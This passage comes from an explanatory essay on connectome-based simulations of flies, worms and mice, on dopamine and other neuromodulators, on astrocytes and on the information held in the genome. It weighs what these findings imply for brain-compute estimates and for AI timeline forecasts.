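The model was correct for 95% of the types, but predicting "no movement" every time would have been correct for 87%. More impressively, 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct. Of all 164 predictions the group tested, including those from other experiments on feeding and grooming, 91% were correct. Excluding the screen of 106 types, 84% were correct.

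Some of the model's correct predictions were new. Earlier work suggested that a class of taste neurons called Ir94e attracts flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that these neurons suppress feeding, and experiments confirmed it.

The model makes some errors because its neurons are silent until something excites them. Activating an inhibitory neuron on its own therefore has no effect, whereas in a real brain it can quiet a cell that was holding back a movement. The model also failed on a neuron that seems to signal with peptides. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the exact firing rates to be right, so their tests support using the model to identify which neurons take part in a response, but provide little evidence about precise timing.

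### A fly visual system trained to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the fly's motion-detecting pathways. They took the model's 1.5 million connections from the connectome. The 734 unknown values were the resting voltage and response speed of each cell type and the strength of a synapse between each pair of connected types. They set these values by using backpropagation to train the network, with a small decoder attached, to estimate movement in film clips, without using any recordings from a fly.

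The group trained 50 such networks and compared the ten best with experiments. The median prediction of the ten was correct for all 32 cell types known to respond more strongly to either brightening or darkening. This was an easy test, because networks with the right wiring and random values for the unknowns also did well. Predicting which direction of motion a cell prefers was harder and required both the detailed wiring and the training.

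Even with both, the 50 networks did not all reach the same solution. T4c cells respond to upward motion. Some networks reproduced this, some had T4c preferring downward motion, and others gave it no preference. The networks in which T4c preferred downward motion had only 0.4% more error on the film clips than the correct ones.

Most of the model's neurons have no spatial structure, which earlier work had found to be a good approximation for such small cells. The exception is CT1, a very large neuron that spans the whole visual lobe and whose parts act almost independently. Lappalainen and colleagues gave it a separate compartment for every column of the visual field in each of two regions. Pyramidal neurons in human cortex are also large, so the success of simple models for small fly neurons is weak evidence that such models would work for pyramidal neurons.

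### Predicting the mouse's visual cortex

The MICrONS project studied a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). The mouse watched videos while a microscope recorded the activity of about 76,000 neurons over 14 sessions. The team then sliced and imaged the same tissue, which contains roughly 500 million synapses.

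The project's predictive model, described in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (2025), is a deep network trained on recorded neural responses to natural videos. It could then predict responses to other kinds of image. Unlike the fly models, it was not built from the wiring, and its internal units do not stand for particular neurons. Researchers compared its description of each cell with the anatomy afterwards. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) used a network of this kind to show that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect.

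The model therefore shows that these cells' activity is predictable, but not that simple neurons wired like the cortex would produce it. A deep network can reproduce whatever the dendrites compute, as the seven-layer network did for a single simulated cell. The recordings also included only 6 to 10 measurements a second, too few to test spike timing.

### The worm that nobody has emulated

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986, but nobody has yet built a convincing digital worm. This suggests that wiring and simple neuron models are not enough. Zanichelli and colleagues review the attempts. OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, can produce basic crawling, but its simulated nervous system receives no feedback from the body. BAAIWorm (2024) adds that feedback, and its simulated worm, with 136 neurons, zigzags towards an attractive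 chemical. It models each neuron in many compartments with 14 kinds of ion channel, but its builders could check only five neurons against electrical recordings. The extra detail has not produced the worm's full behaviour either, partly because nobody has measured most of the values that a detailed model needs.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured directly how signals spread between neurons. They used light to activate single neurons in 113 worms, one every 30 seconds, while recording the others. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, stimulating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

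Responses tended to be stronger in the neuron pairs where a simulation based on the connectome predicted strong responses. But the simulation's R² was below zero, meaning that its predictions were less accurate than using the average response for every pair. Fitting the strength and sign of every known connection to the data improved the agreement, but it was still poor.

Some of the missing signals do not travel through synapses. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, yet many cells responded to it. Three of these responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that cannot release certain chemicals, including peptides, outside synapses. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that may communicate only this way. They suggest this signalling may work especially well in such a small animal, because peptides have to diffuse to their targets. The worms were also immobilised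 and genetically altered, and some of the mismatch may come from wrong assumptions in the simulation.

Randi and colleagues described each measured connection with a simple response curve, and a simulation built from these curves predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring-based model did. This matters for brain-compute estimates because the wiring-based model mainly lacked information about which neurons influence which, and adding that information did not require more computation inside each neuron. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) also fitted a small network to data and compared its simulated signal map with Randi's.

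### Virtual flies in 2026

In 2026 Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. It had connected Shiu's brain model to a simulated body. Human Progress' *The first multi-behavior brain upload* repeats Eon's statement that the brain model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. That figure matches the result of the proboscis screen, where most of the correct predictions were of no movement.

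*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill and three colleagues, 2026) showed that realistic walking in a simulated body is weak evidence that the model controlling it reproduces a real brain circuit. The team connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements, and the result walked like a fly. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, who led the visual-system work with Lappalainen, thinks that any random network connected to a fly body in this way might walk. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, agreed that Eon's fly is not a full copy. Later in the year, people posted demos online of simulated fly brains playing video games. Mineault found that most of the demos whose code he could inspect do not run the full loop from sensation to movement.

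A more careful attempt came from Janelia, Turaga's institute. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), an article for China Science Daily, reports that Janelia researchers linked each of a simulated fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and also connected thousands of sensory bristles and other receptors. When they prompted the fly to turn, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity patterns like those in living flies. This is a stronger test than realistic walking because it checks activity inside the nervous system.

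Larger animals are much further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no team had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. The larval zebrafish is the most promising vertebrate. One group has recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish and plans to release that fish's connectome, which would allow a direct test of how well wiring predicts activity. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away.

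### Which circuits get modelled

Shiu and colleagues chose feeding because its inputs and outputs are well defined and they could check their model against earlier experiments. Lappalainen and colleagues chose motion detection for similar reasons. Both circuits turn a stimulus into a response quickly, and fly wiring varies little between individuals. Nobody has yet simulated a whole fly brain with realistic background activity, so these successes are weak evidence that simple neuron models can reproduce sleep, long-term memory or anything else that depends on a brain's ongoing state.

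Publication adds a second bias, since a simple model that fits makes a better paper than one that fails. As an invented example, suppose simple models work for 90% of circuits if cellular detail rarely matters, and for 40% if it often does. A success on a randomly chosen circuit then favours the view that detail rarely matters by 2.25 to 1. But if modellers try five circuits and publish whenever at least one works, a published success is almost certain if detail rarely matters and 92% likely if it often does, so the ratio falls to about 1.08 to 1. Shiu's study is stronger evidence than that ratio suggests, because it used one model for everything, screened every cell type the group could match, and reported the failures.

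### What this does to high estimates of brain computation

The fly results are evidence that a simulation can make useful predictions without tracking molecules. They are much weaker evidence about whether it must model dendrites, because most of the fly's neurons are small and the tests were coarse. The worm results show that a simulation needs more than the wiring, but the missing signals could take little compute to add.

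Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 million to 4 million FLOP/s per mouse neuron, using point-neuron and five-compartment models. At those rates, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would need about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That is around the top of Carlsmith's range and far below the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s implied by the seven-layer network.

The simulations seem to justify a modest update. Suppose a forecaster gave a 20% chance that matching the brain takes 10¹⁸ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, and thinks the simulation results are 1.5 times as likely if the lower figure is right. That forecaster would cut the 20% to about 14%. The higher figure would mean a delay of 2.9 years at 10.7-fold annual growth, so the average forecast moves about two months earlier if machines have to match the brain's computation. If there is only a 10% chance that they have to, it moves about a week earlier.

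### Why progress in emulation says little about timelines

Emulation and AI have different bottlenecks, and what emulation lacks most is measurements. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neurons would take only about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Memory and moving data between chips are harder hardware problems. They also report that one method can predict the worm's neural activity for about 20 time steps after training on 284 worms, and would need roughly 8,400 worms to reach 180 steps, or about two minutes.

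Slow progress on the worm is therefore a poor reason to expect slow progress in AI. In the 15 years since OpenWorm began, no one has emulated the worm, which has about 300 neurons. Over the same period, AI systems have gone from struggling to label photographs to settling mathematical problems that had been open for decades.

Fast progress in emulation may be a result of AI progress, so it would not show that AI is close either. AI tracing helped cut the cost of reconstructing a neuron from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish work. For the mouse, Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate of $200–300 million for imaging and another $7–21 billion for human proofreading. Better software could remove much of the proofreading cost without bringing anyone closer to knowing how the cortex learns.

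An emulation of a piece of mammalian cortex would be more useful to a forecaster if it learned new tasks as an animal does. Researchers could then change its learning rules one at a time to find out which ones it needs, and engineers might be able to copy those. The MICrONS wiring diagram covers about 0.2% of a mouse brain and shows the synapses at one moment, but not the rules by which they change.

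## Neuromodulators and glia

Chemicals called neuromodulators can change what a neural circuit does by altering how its neurons respond and how much they learn, without changing which neurons are connected. The best known are dopamine, noradrenaline, serotonin and acetylcholine, and the brain also uses dozens of peptides this way.

An ordinary neurotransmitter such as glutamate opens a channel in the next neuron and changes its voltage within about a millisecond. Most neuromodulator receptors instead start a chain of chemical reactions inside the receiving cell, which may take a tenth of a second to have an effect and minutes to wear off. Neuromodulators often spread beyond the synapse to any nearby cell with the right receptors. They usually change properties such as how easily the cell fires or how readily its synapses change.

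The distinction isn't strict, since acetylcholine opens fast channels at some receptors and works slowly at others. But the difference in reach is large. Two clusters in the human brainstem, with roughly 50,000 neurons in total, supply noradrenaline to most of the brain.

### One circuit, several rhythms

The clearest case is a circuit of about 30 neurons that moves the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. Eve Marder, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, has studied it for decades. The circuit produces a fast rhythm, roughly once a second, that filters food, and a slower one that works a set of internal teeth. It keeps running in a dish, where researchers can add one chemical at a time.

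When researchers block the nerve that delivers neuromodulators, the fast rhythm slows or stops. Different modulators restart it in different forms, and some neurons can switch from one rhythm to the other. Around 2000, Swensen and Marder showed that several peptides switch on the same electrical current but have different effects because each has receptors on a different set of neurons.

A wiring diagram of this circuit would therefore not reveal which rhythm it is producing. This is a serious problem for brain emulation but a small one for AI, because a single unit can have the same flexibility if a modulator sets two of its numbers:

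y = f(g × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …) + b)

The modulator changes the gain g and the offset b but not the weights. Language models are at least as flexible, since the same weights can produce a legal summary or a computer program, depending on the prompt.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the fast circuit and found that versions with very different settings could produce almost the same rhythm. A machine that only has to reproduce the behaviour may not need to copy any particular animal's settings.

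### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine has the best-developed theory of any neuromodulator, and much of it came from computer science. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference (TD) learning in the early 1980s, drawing on data about how animals learn. The learner keeps a prediction V(s) of the future reward it expects from its current state s. After each step it calculates an error:

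δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less. The learner then moves V(s) a little in the direction of δ.

Suppose a bell rings at unpredictable times and juice worth 1 arrives two steps later. γ is 0.9, every prediction starts at zero, and each update corrects half of the error. On the first trial, the only error occurs when the juice arrives, and correcting half of it raises the prediction for the halfway point to 0.5. On the second trial, reaching the halfway point produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the juice produces an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

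| Trial | Error at the bell | Error halfway | Error when juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| After long training, juice withheld | 0.81 | 0 | −1 |

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes how dopamine neurons in monkeys responded to juice and to a light that predicted it. Before training, most of the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired at the light and no longer at the juice. When the juice failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due, more than a second after the light.

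The match is one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience, according to a review by Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. Steinberg and colleagues (2013) also found causal evidence. An animal that already knows a light predicts food normally learns nothing about a sound added to the light, because it already expects the food. When the researchers stimulated rats' dopamine neurons in this situation, the rats did learn about the added cue.

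In this theory, dopamine carries one number to a great many synapses, whereas backpropagation calculates a separate error for every weight. A single number cannot identify which synapses contributed to the outcome, so each synapse would need a record of its own recent activity for dopamine to act on.

### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The same reward can make some dopamine neurons fire more and others fire less, which would not happen if they all compared it with the same average prediction. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of liquid at random. When the amount was 5 microlitres, 13 of 40 neurons fired significantly above their baseline and 10 significantly below it. The differences were stable across trials and also appeared among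 the neurons of a single mouse.

Distributional reinforcement learning, an algorithm from AI research, predicts this. Its channels differ in how heavily they weight good surprises relative to bad ones. Suppose a reward is 0 or 10 with equal probability. A channel that weights both kinds of surprise equally settles on a prediction of 5. One that weights good surprises three times as heavily as bad ones settles at 7.5, the value of v for which 3 × (10 − v) = v. One with the opposite bias settles at 2.5. Together the channels describe the spread of possible rewards as well as the average. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* (2024) reports similar diversity among single neurons in primate cortex.

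Dabney and colleagues note that distributional methods can at least double the performance of some artificial systems. But researchers used these methods in machines before finding them in mice, so the mouse finding doesn't give forecasters a new algorithm to add.

### Looking back from a reward to its cause

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that the prediction-error theory is wrong even for the dopamine pathway where its support is strongest. They propose that an animal that receives a reward searches its memory for events that preceded the reward more often than chance would explain, and that dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

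They designed eleven tests in which the two theories make different predictions. In the simplest, mice with no experience of the task received drops of sugar water at random times. TD learning predicts that the dopamine response will shrink slightly as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. The response grew in every mouse, even though they had licked eagerly from the first drop. In another test, they lengthened the delay between a sound and its reward from 3 to 9 seconds. Under TD learning, the longer delay should have made the sound less valuable and reduced the dopamine response to it, but the response did not change significantly.

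Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) responded with an experiment in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*. Mice learned that water followed odour A 75% of the time. The team then gave some mice extra water without warning, and both their licking and their dopamine response to odour A fell. Other mice received the same extra water after a new odour, and their licking did not change, while their dopamine response fell by less.

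Odour A preceded the same share of rewards in both groups, so a theory based on looking back from rewards has trouble explaining the difference. TD learning can explain it if the model also predicts reward during the wait between trials. Unannounced water makes waiting more valuable, so odour A is a smaller improvement over waiting. But the theory's predictions then depend heavily on how the modeller divides time into states, which researchers cannot observe directly.

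Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) continued the dispute in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which compared two ways of making mice stop responding to a sound. Mice that heard the sound without its reward relearned the link quickly when the reward returned. Mice that also received rewards after a different sound relearned it about as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. When the team suppressed dopamine neurons during those other rewards, the old memory survived. A recurrent network trained on reward prediction errors did not reproduce the basic difference between the two groups.

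The same laboratory found a simple rule for how fast mice learn. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, paired a tone with sugar water at different intervals. Multiplying the average number of trials by the interval gives nearly the same total each time:

| Interval between trials | Trials needed to learn | Approximate total time |
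|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |

Mice can therefore look ten times as efficient with data when trials are ten times as far apart. Ordinary TD learning does not predict this, although a programmer could add the effect by making the learning rate proportional to the time since the last reward.

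The outcome of the dispute matters less for forecasts than for neuroscience, because both theories can be written as short programs that run on an ordinary computer. If Jeong is right, engineers might gain a better way to assign credit when rewards are rare. But the experiments tested thirsty mice on tasks with only a handful of cues, so they don't show that the new method would beat those engineers already use.

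### A teaching signal without reward

Some dopamine signals have little to do with reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a sound was mostly high or low (*Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, 2025). They measured dopamine in the tail of the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives input from the auditory cortex. Dopamine there rose when the mice moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere, and did not respond to surprises in the size of the reward.

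The signal behaved like an action prediction error, the difference between the action an animal takes and how strongly it expected to take that action. It shrank as the mice learned the task, then grew again when a burst of white noise replaced a familiar sound and the mice made the usual movement in response. Stimulating dopamine release as the mice made a choice led them to favour that choice over the course of the session, but did not make them more likely to choose it on the stimulated trial.

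In the team's simulation, a learner that only repeated its past actions never learned which side was correct. A reward-based learner could master the task alone, but it learned faster with the repetition system attached. Once the reward system was mostly choosing correctly, repetition strengthened the right habits. Mice without dopamine input to this region learned more slowly and reached a lower level of performance. Distillation, in which engineers train one network to copy another's outputs, is loosely similar.

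In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) found that dopamine release in rats also follows errors in predicting cues that have no value, which is closer to how a language model learns from text. In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) found that reward prediction errors dominate the dopamine signal in the striatum, while stimulus intensity matters more in the prefrontal cortex and amygdala. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either substantially improve the TD theory or abandon it.

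### Learning rate, gain and patience

In 2002 Kenji Doya proposed that the major neuromodulators other than dopamine control the settings of a reinforcement learner. The evidence linking each one to a particular setting is much weaker than the evidence for dopamine's role, and all of these chemicals have other effects.

Doya proposed that acetylcholine sets the learning rate, which is how far a single error moves a prediction. A high rate makes sense when the world has changed, and a low one when outcomes are just noisy. *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates* (Simoens, Braem and colleagues, 2026) reports that people adjust their learning rate both quickly and slowly, and suggests that part of the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, may represent the slow adjustment. This behaviour fits Doya's proposal but doesn't show which chemical is responsible.

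Noradrenaline may control gain, which determines how strongly a small difference between options affects a choice. If one option scores 0.6 and another 0.4, a standard choice rule picks the better one 55% of the time at a gain of 1 and 88% of the time at a gain of 10. Language models have the same control, called temperature, which is the inverse of gain.

Serotonin may control patience, which the discount factor γ represents in the TD formula. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away is worth 0.35 now if γ is 0.9, and 0.90 if γ is 0.99. Miyazaki and colleagues (2014) activated serotonin neurons in mice with light, and the mice waited longer for delayed food. That could reflect a higher γ or greater confidence that the food would come.

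### Noradrenaline acts through astrocytes

The brain has about as many glia, or non-neuronal cells, as neurons. Astrocytes, the glia most relevant to computation, have fine branches that wrap around synapses. They clear away used neurotransmitter and help feed neurons. Their internal calcium levels rise and fall over seconds, and they release chemicals that affect neurons, but they do not fire spikes.

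Three studies published in *Science* in May 2025 reported a larger role for astrocytes in neuromodulation. In one, Lefton and colleagues worked with slices of mouse brain in which noradrenaline weakens synapses. The effect did not depend on noradrenaline receptors on the neurons, but it disappeared when the team deleted the receptors from astrocytes. Astrocytes respond to noradrenaline by releasing a chemical that reduces the synapses' output.

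Chen and colleagues found a similar pathway in living zebrafish larvae. When a larva swims in a virtual environment that doesn't move in response, it struggles for a while and then gives up. Noradrenaline neurons respond to the failed attempts and excite astrocytes, which release a chemical that leads neurons to suppress swimming. Guttenplan and colleagues showed that in flies, the insect counterparts of noradrenaline can make astrocytes respond to transmitters that otherwise don't affect them.

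These experiments show that some circuits cannot work normally without astrocytes, but they give little evidence of how much computation the astrocytes do. A program could use a counter to imitate the zebrafish's decision to give up. The counter would rise after each failed attempt, decay over time and stop the swimming when it passed a threshold.

### A theory of memory in astrocytes

*Neuron–Astrocyte Associative Memory* (Kozachkov, Slotine and Krotov, 2025) makes a much stronger claim, based on a mathematical model rather than an experiment. An associative memory recovers a whole stored pattern from part of it. The classic version, with N neurons and about N² weights, can store a number of patterns proportional to N. In the new model, an astrocyte branch wraps each of the N² synapses and the branches influence one another through calcium, so the number of stored patterns can grow in proportion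 to N³.

The extra capacity requires many more adjustable numbers. The model stores the memories in the strengths of couplings between pairs of branches, and N² branches have about N⁴ possible couplings, or 100 million for 100 neurons. Since N³ patterns of N bits each contain N⁴ bits, the capacity per adjustable number is of the same order as in the classic network.

Experiments have not yet shown that astrocytes store memories this way, or that they have separately adjustable couplings between so many branches. Even if they do, AI may already have most of this capability, because a transformer is one limiting case of the model.

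### What slow signals cost to compute

Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s assumes that signals other than ordinary spikes and synapses add little. A rough calculation shows why this is plausible for neuromodulators. Divide the brain's 1.2 litres into cubes a tenth of a millimetre wide, which gives about 1.2 billion cubes. Suppose a computer follows 100 chemicals in each cube, updating every concentration ten times a second at 10 FLOP per update:

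1.2 × 10⁹ cubes × 100 chemicals × 10 updates/s × 10 FLOP ≈ 10¹³ FLOP/s

A simulation must also include the chemicals' effects on neurons. Recalculating ten properties of each of 10¹¹ neurons ten times a second, again at 10 FLOP each, takes 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The total is about 11% of Carlsmith's central estimate. If machines had to match the brain's computation, adding that total would move the forecast date back by about two weeks at 10.7-fold annual growth in effective compute.

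The result depends heavily on the size of the cubes. If concentrations mattered at a scale of one micrometre, there would be a million times as many cubes, and the first figure would rise to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. A program could reduce this by computing concentrations only where cells release or detect each chemical, but the saving would depend on how many such places there are.

Astrocytes raise the same problem. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses had its own astrocyte signal, updated once a second at 10 FLOP per update, computing those signals would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. That would multiply the central estimate by 2 to 11 and imply a delay of three and a half months to a year.

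Neuromodulators could also increase the computation needed to model each neuron. They often work by changing particular ion channels, which a simple model neuron doesn't have. If their effects could not be summarised as changes in gain and threshold, every neuron might need something like the Hodgkin-Huxley model. The whole brain would then require 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, implying a delay of 1.9 years. Such detail may matter in the stomach circuit, because its neurons' own currents help to generate the rhythm. It is unknown whether the same is true of the circuits people use to reason.

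### What machines already have

Artificial systems have versions of most of these functions. TD learning and learned value functions are standard in reinforcement learning. Some developers of reasoning models now train them without a separate value network. For example, DeepSeek's GRPO method has a model attempt the same problem several times and compares each score with the group's average. If two of eight attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an error of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25 (the method then rescales these numbers). These are still reward prediction errors, with the group's average as the prediction.

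Gating, in which one signal controls whether another passes, has been part of recurrent networks since the 1990s. Adam, a widely used training method, adjusts the step size for each weight according to how large and how variable its recent gradients have been. Meta-learning, or learning how to learn, also has a machine version. Wang and colleagues (2018) used a dopamine-like error to train a recurrent network on many related tasks, and the network could then learn new related tasks with its weights frozen. Language models have a similar ability, called in-context learning.

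Control over lasting learning has the weakest counterpart in language models. In an animal, a surprising or dangerous event can release chemicals that make synapses change more, so the brain adjusts how much it learns from an experience as it happens. A deployed language model can write itself a note about an important event, but its developers usually decide whether any of that experience enters the weights, often months later. Developers also have to supply the reward r in the TD formula, whereas animals are born with circuits that provide some of it.

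### What neuromodulators add to a forecast

Dopamine easily passes the first two of the four questions. Researchers have recorded its signals in several species, and blocking or removing it makes animals learn worse. The noradrenaline pathway through astrocytes passes in zebrafish, where it changes behaviour. Memory storage in astrocytes does not yet pass the first question, so it should hardly affect a forecast. Someone who gives a 20% chance that astrocytes need 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a 10% chance that machines have to match the brain's computation, should move their average forecast later by about a week.

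On the third question, the known functions take little compute to reproduce. TD learning takes one line of arithmetic, and gain, patience and learning rate are each a single number.

The fourth question leaves one reason to forecast a later date. If transformative AI has to learn on the job for months, and neither notes nor frequent retraining can replace weight changes that the system regulates itself, then machines lack something that neuromodulators help to provide in brains. The delay would be the time needed to find a learning rule that is safe to leave running. A dopamine-like signal would not be enough, because it can set how much a network changes but does not stop those changes from overwriting what the network has already learned.

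## Inborn rewards and the information in the genome

Developers choose what to reward an artificial network for, but an animal's brain has to produce its own rewards, and evolution shaped many of them. In 2016 Marblestone, Wayne and Kording proposed that these internal rewards are a large part of how brains learn so well. They suggested that the brain works to reduce many cost functions (measures of failure, like the loss function of an artificial network), which vary between brain areas and change as the animal develops. A language model is trained mostly on one, its error in predicting the next piece of text.

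Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research, develops the idea in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. He thinks AI has largely mastered network architectures and learning rules but has neglected training signals. He called this a personal hunch in an interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025). If he is right, existing networks might learn far more from the same experience with better training signals.

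### A learner and its teacher

Marblestone relies heavily on Steven Byrnes, the safety researcher who expects a brain-like method to overtake language models. In *Two subsystems*, a chapter of an online series that he revised in January 2026, Byrnes divides the brain into two parts:

- The learning part includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, cerebellum and most of the striatum, and takes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Byrnes thinks its adjustable connections start out random, so its early outputs are useless.
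- The steering part consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are mostly inborn. They run reflexes and send the learning part rewards and other training signals, including some of those that dopamine carries.

On this account, the learning parts of human and squirrel brains are much alike, but people learn to seek status and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their steering parts reward different things.

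The steering part also needs its own sensory processing. For a mouse, a dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and triggers escape. Evolution could not have relied on the visual cortex to trigger escape, because the cortex learns its categories during life and no gene can specify which of its neurons will come to represent birds.

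### How a fixed circuit can respond to a new idea

Many human rewards depend on learned ideas. People feel ashamed of making a mistake in front of a scientist they admire, although no inborn circuit can recognise a scientist. Byrnes proposes that parts of the brain he calls Thought Assessors learn to predict what the steering part is about to do.

Marblestone's example is a spider. A small dark object skittering towards the body sets off an inborn flinch. An assessor receives signals from many cortical neurons and tries to predict the flinch slightly ahead of time. Byrnes's theory does not settle the exact learning rule, but a simple one would be:

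p = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …

change in wᵢ = η × (f − p) × cᵢ

Each c is the activity of one cortical neuron, p is the predicted flinch, f is 1 if a flinch follows and 0 otherwise, and η is a small learning rate. If a neuron that represents spiders is the only one active, and a flinch follows eight times out of ten, its weight settles near 0.8. Because the same neuron responds to the word "spider", the word can also trigger the prediction. The steering part can then use that prediction to compute its next reward.

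A few crude inborn cues might therefore be enough to start complex learning. Marblestone cites a 2012 computer model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman that begins with a detector for one object setting another in motion. The mover is often a hand, so the detector provides labels for learning what hands look like. People tend to look at their hands as they use them, so hands and faces together provide labels for learning where someone is looking.

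### Evidence from cells and circuits

Marblestone's main anatomical evidence is a 2023 survey of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who sorted cells into types by the genes they use. A disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone argues that an inborn reflex needs distinctive cell types, with surface proteins that make the right cells connect to each other, while a general learning system can be built from a few types repeated many times.

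This evidence is indirect, because gene activity does not show what a cell connects to or whether it helps train the cortex. The same regions control breathing, temperature and hormones, and might need many cell types for those jobs alone. Marblestone acknowledges that nobody knows what most of these circuits do.

Other experiments come closer to showing inborn teaching signals. In mice, Catherine Dulac's laboratory found hypothalamic circuits that make isolation unpleasant and motivate them to seek company. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely each sung note matches the remembered song of an older bird. The bird must therefore compute a training signal from something it has learned, as Byrnes's theory requires. The circuit suppresses these error signals when the bird sings to a mate. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different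 compartments of a learning centre.

These findings show that brains use specialised training signals. Forecasters need to know how much faster an animal learns with these signals than it would with a few simple rewards, which the findings don't show.

One of Byrnes's own comparisons suggests that the learner's size also matters a great deal. The forebrain region that contains most of the learning part makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

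### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ base pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 0.75 gigabytes

(Patel says 3 gigabytes, which is what the genome would take up at one byte per base pair.) A list of the brain's connections would be much larger. At five bits for each synapse's strength and 37 bits to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, the sizes compare as follows:

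| What the genome would have to store | Size |
|---|---|
| 1,000 reward rules, each a 50-character line of code | 50 kilobytes |
| The strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses | 62.5 terabytes |
| The target neuron of each of those synapses | 460 terabytes |

Storing the brain's synaptic strengths alone would take about 83,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, much of which has nothing to do with the brain. A thousand one-line reward rules would take less than 0.01% of the genome's capacity, though real circuits for detecting faces or threats would each need far more than one line.

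The neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a similar calculation in 2019 and called the limit a "genomic bottleneck". The limit does not apply to the smallest animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 100 million base pairs and roughly 7,000 connections, and listing their targets at 9 bits each would take about 1/3,000 of its genome. But a large brain's wiring has to come from compact rules that the growing animal applies repeatedly.

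A colt can walk within hours of birth, and Zador argued that most animal behaviour owes more to inborn wiring than to clever learning. Byrnes could reply that the wiring for walking lies outside the part of the brain that learns. The genome's size cannot settle this, because the genome is too small to list every weight but could hold a compressed set of useful ones. In artificial networks, researchers have compressed the weights of several standard models by several orders of magnitude, and the networks rebuilt from them could approach fully trained performance before any further learning.

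This kind of compression works when the weights follow a pattern. It could not give a newborn the vocabulary of a particular language or the layout of a city, because neither is related to anything in the genome.

### Whether evolution amounts to pretraining

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel argues that a genome is far too small to hold the weights of a pretrained language model, which take up terabytes. (Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.) He thinks evolution found good loss functions and settings, and that the equivalent of training the weights happens within a lifetime. He is responding to people who argue that it is unfair to compare a child's experience with a language model's training data because evolution has already pretrained the child.

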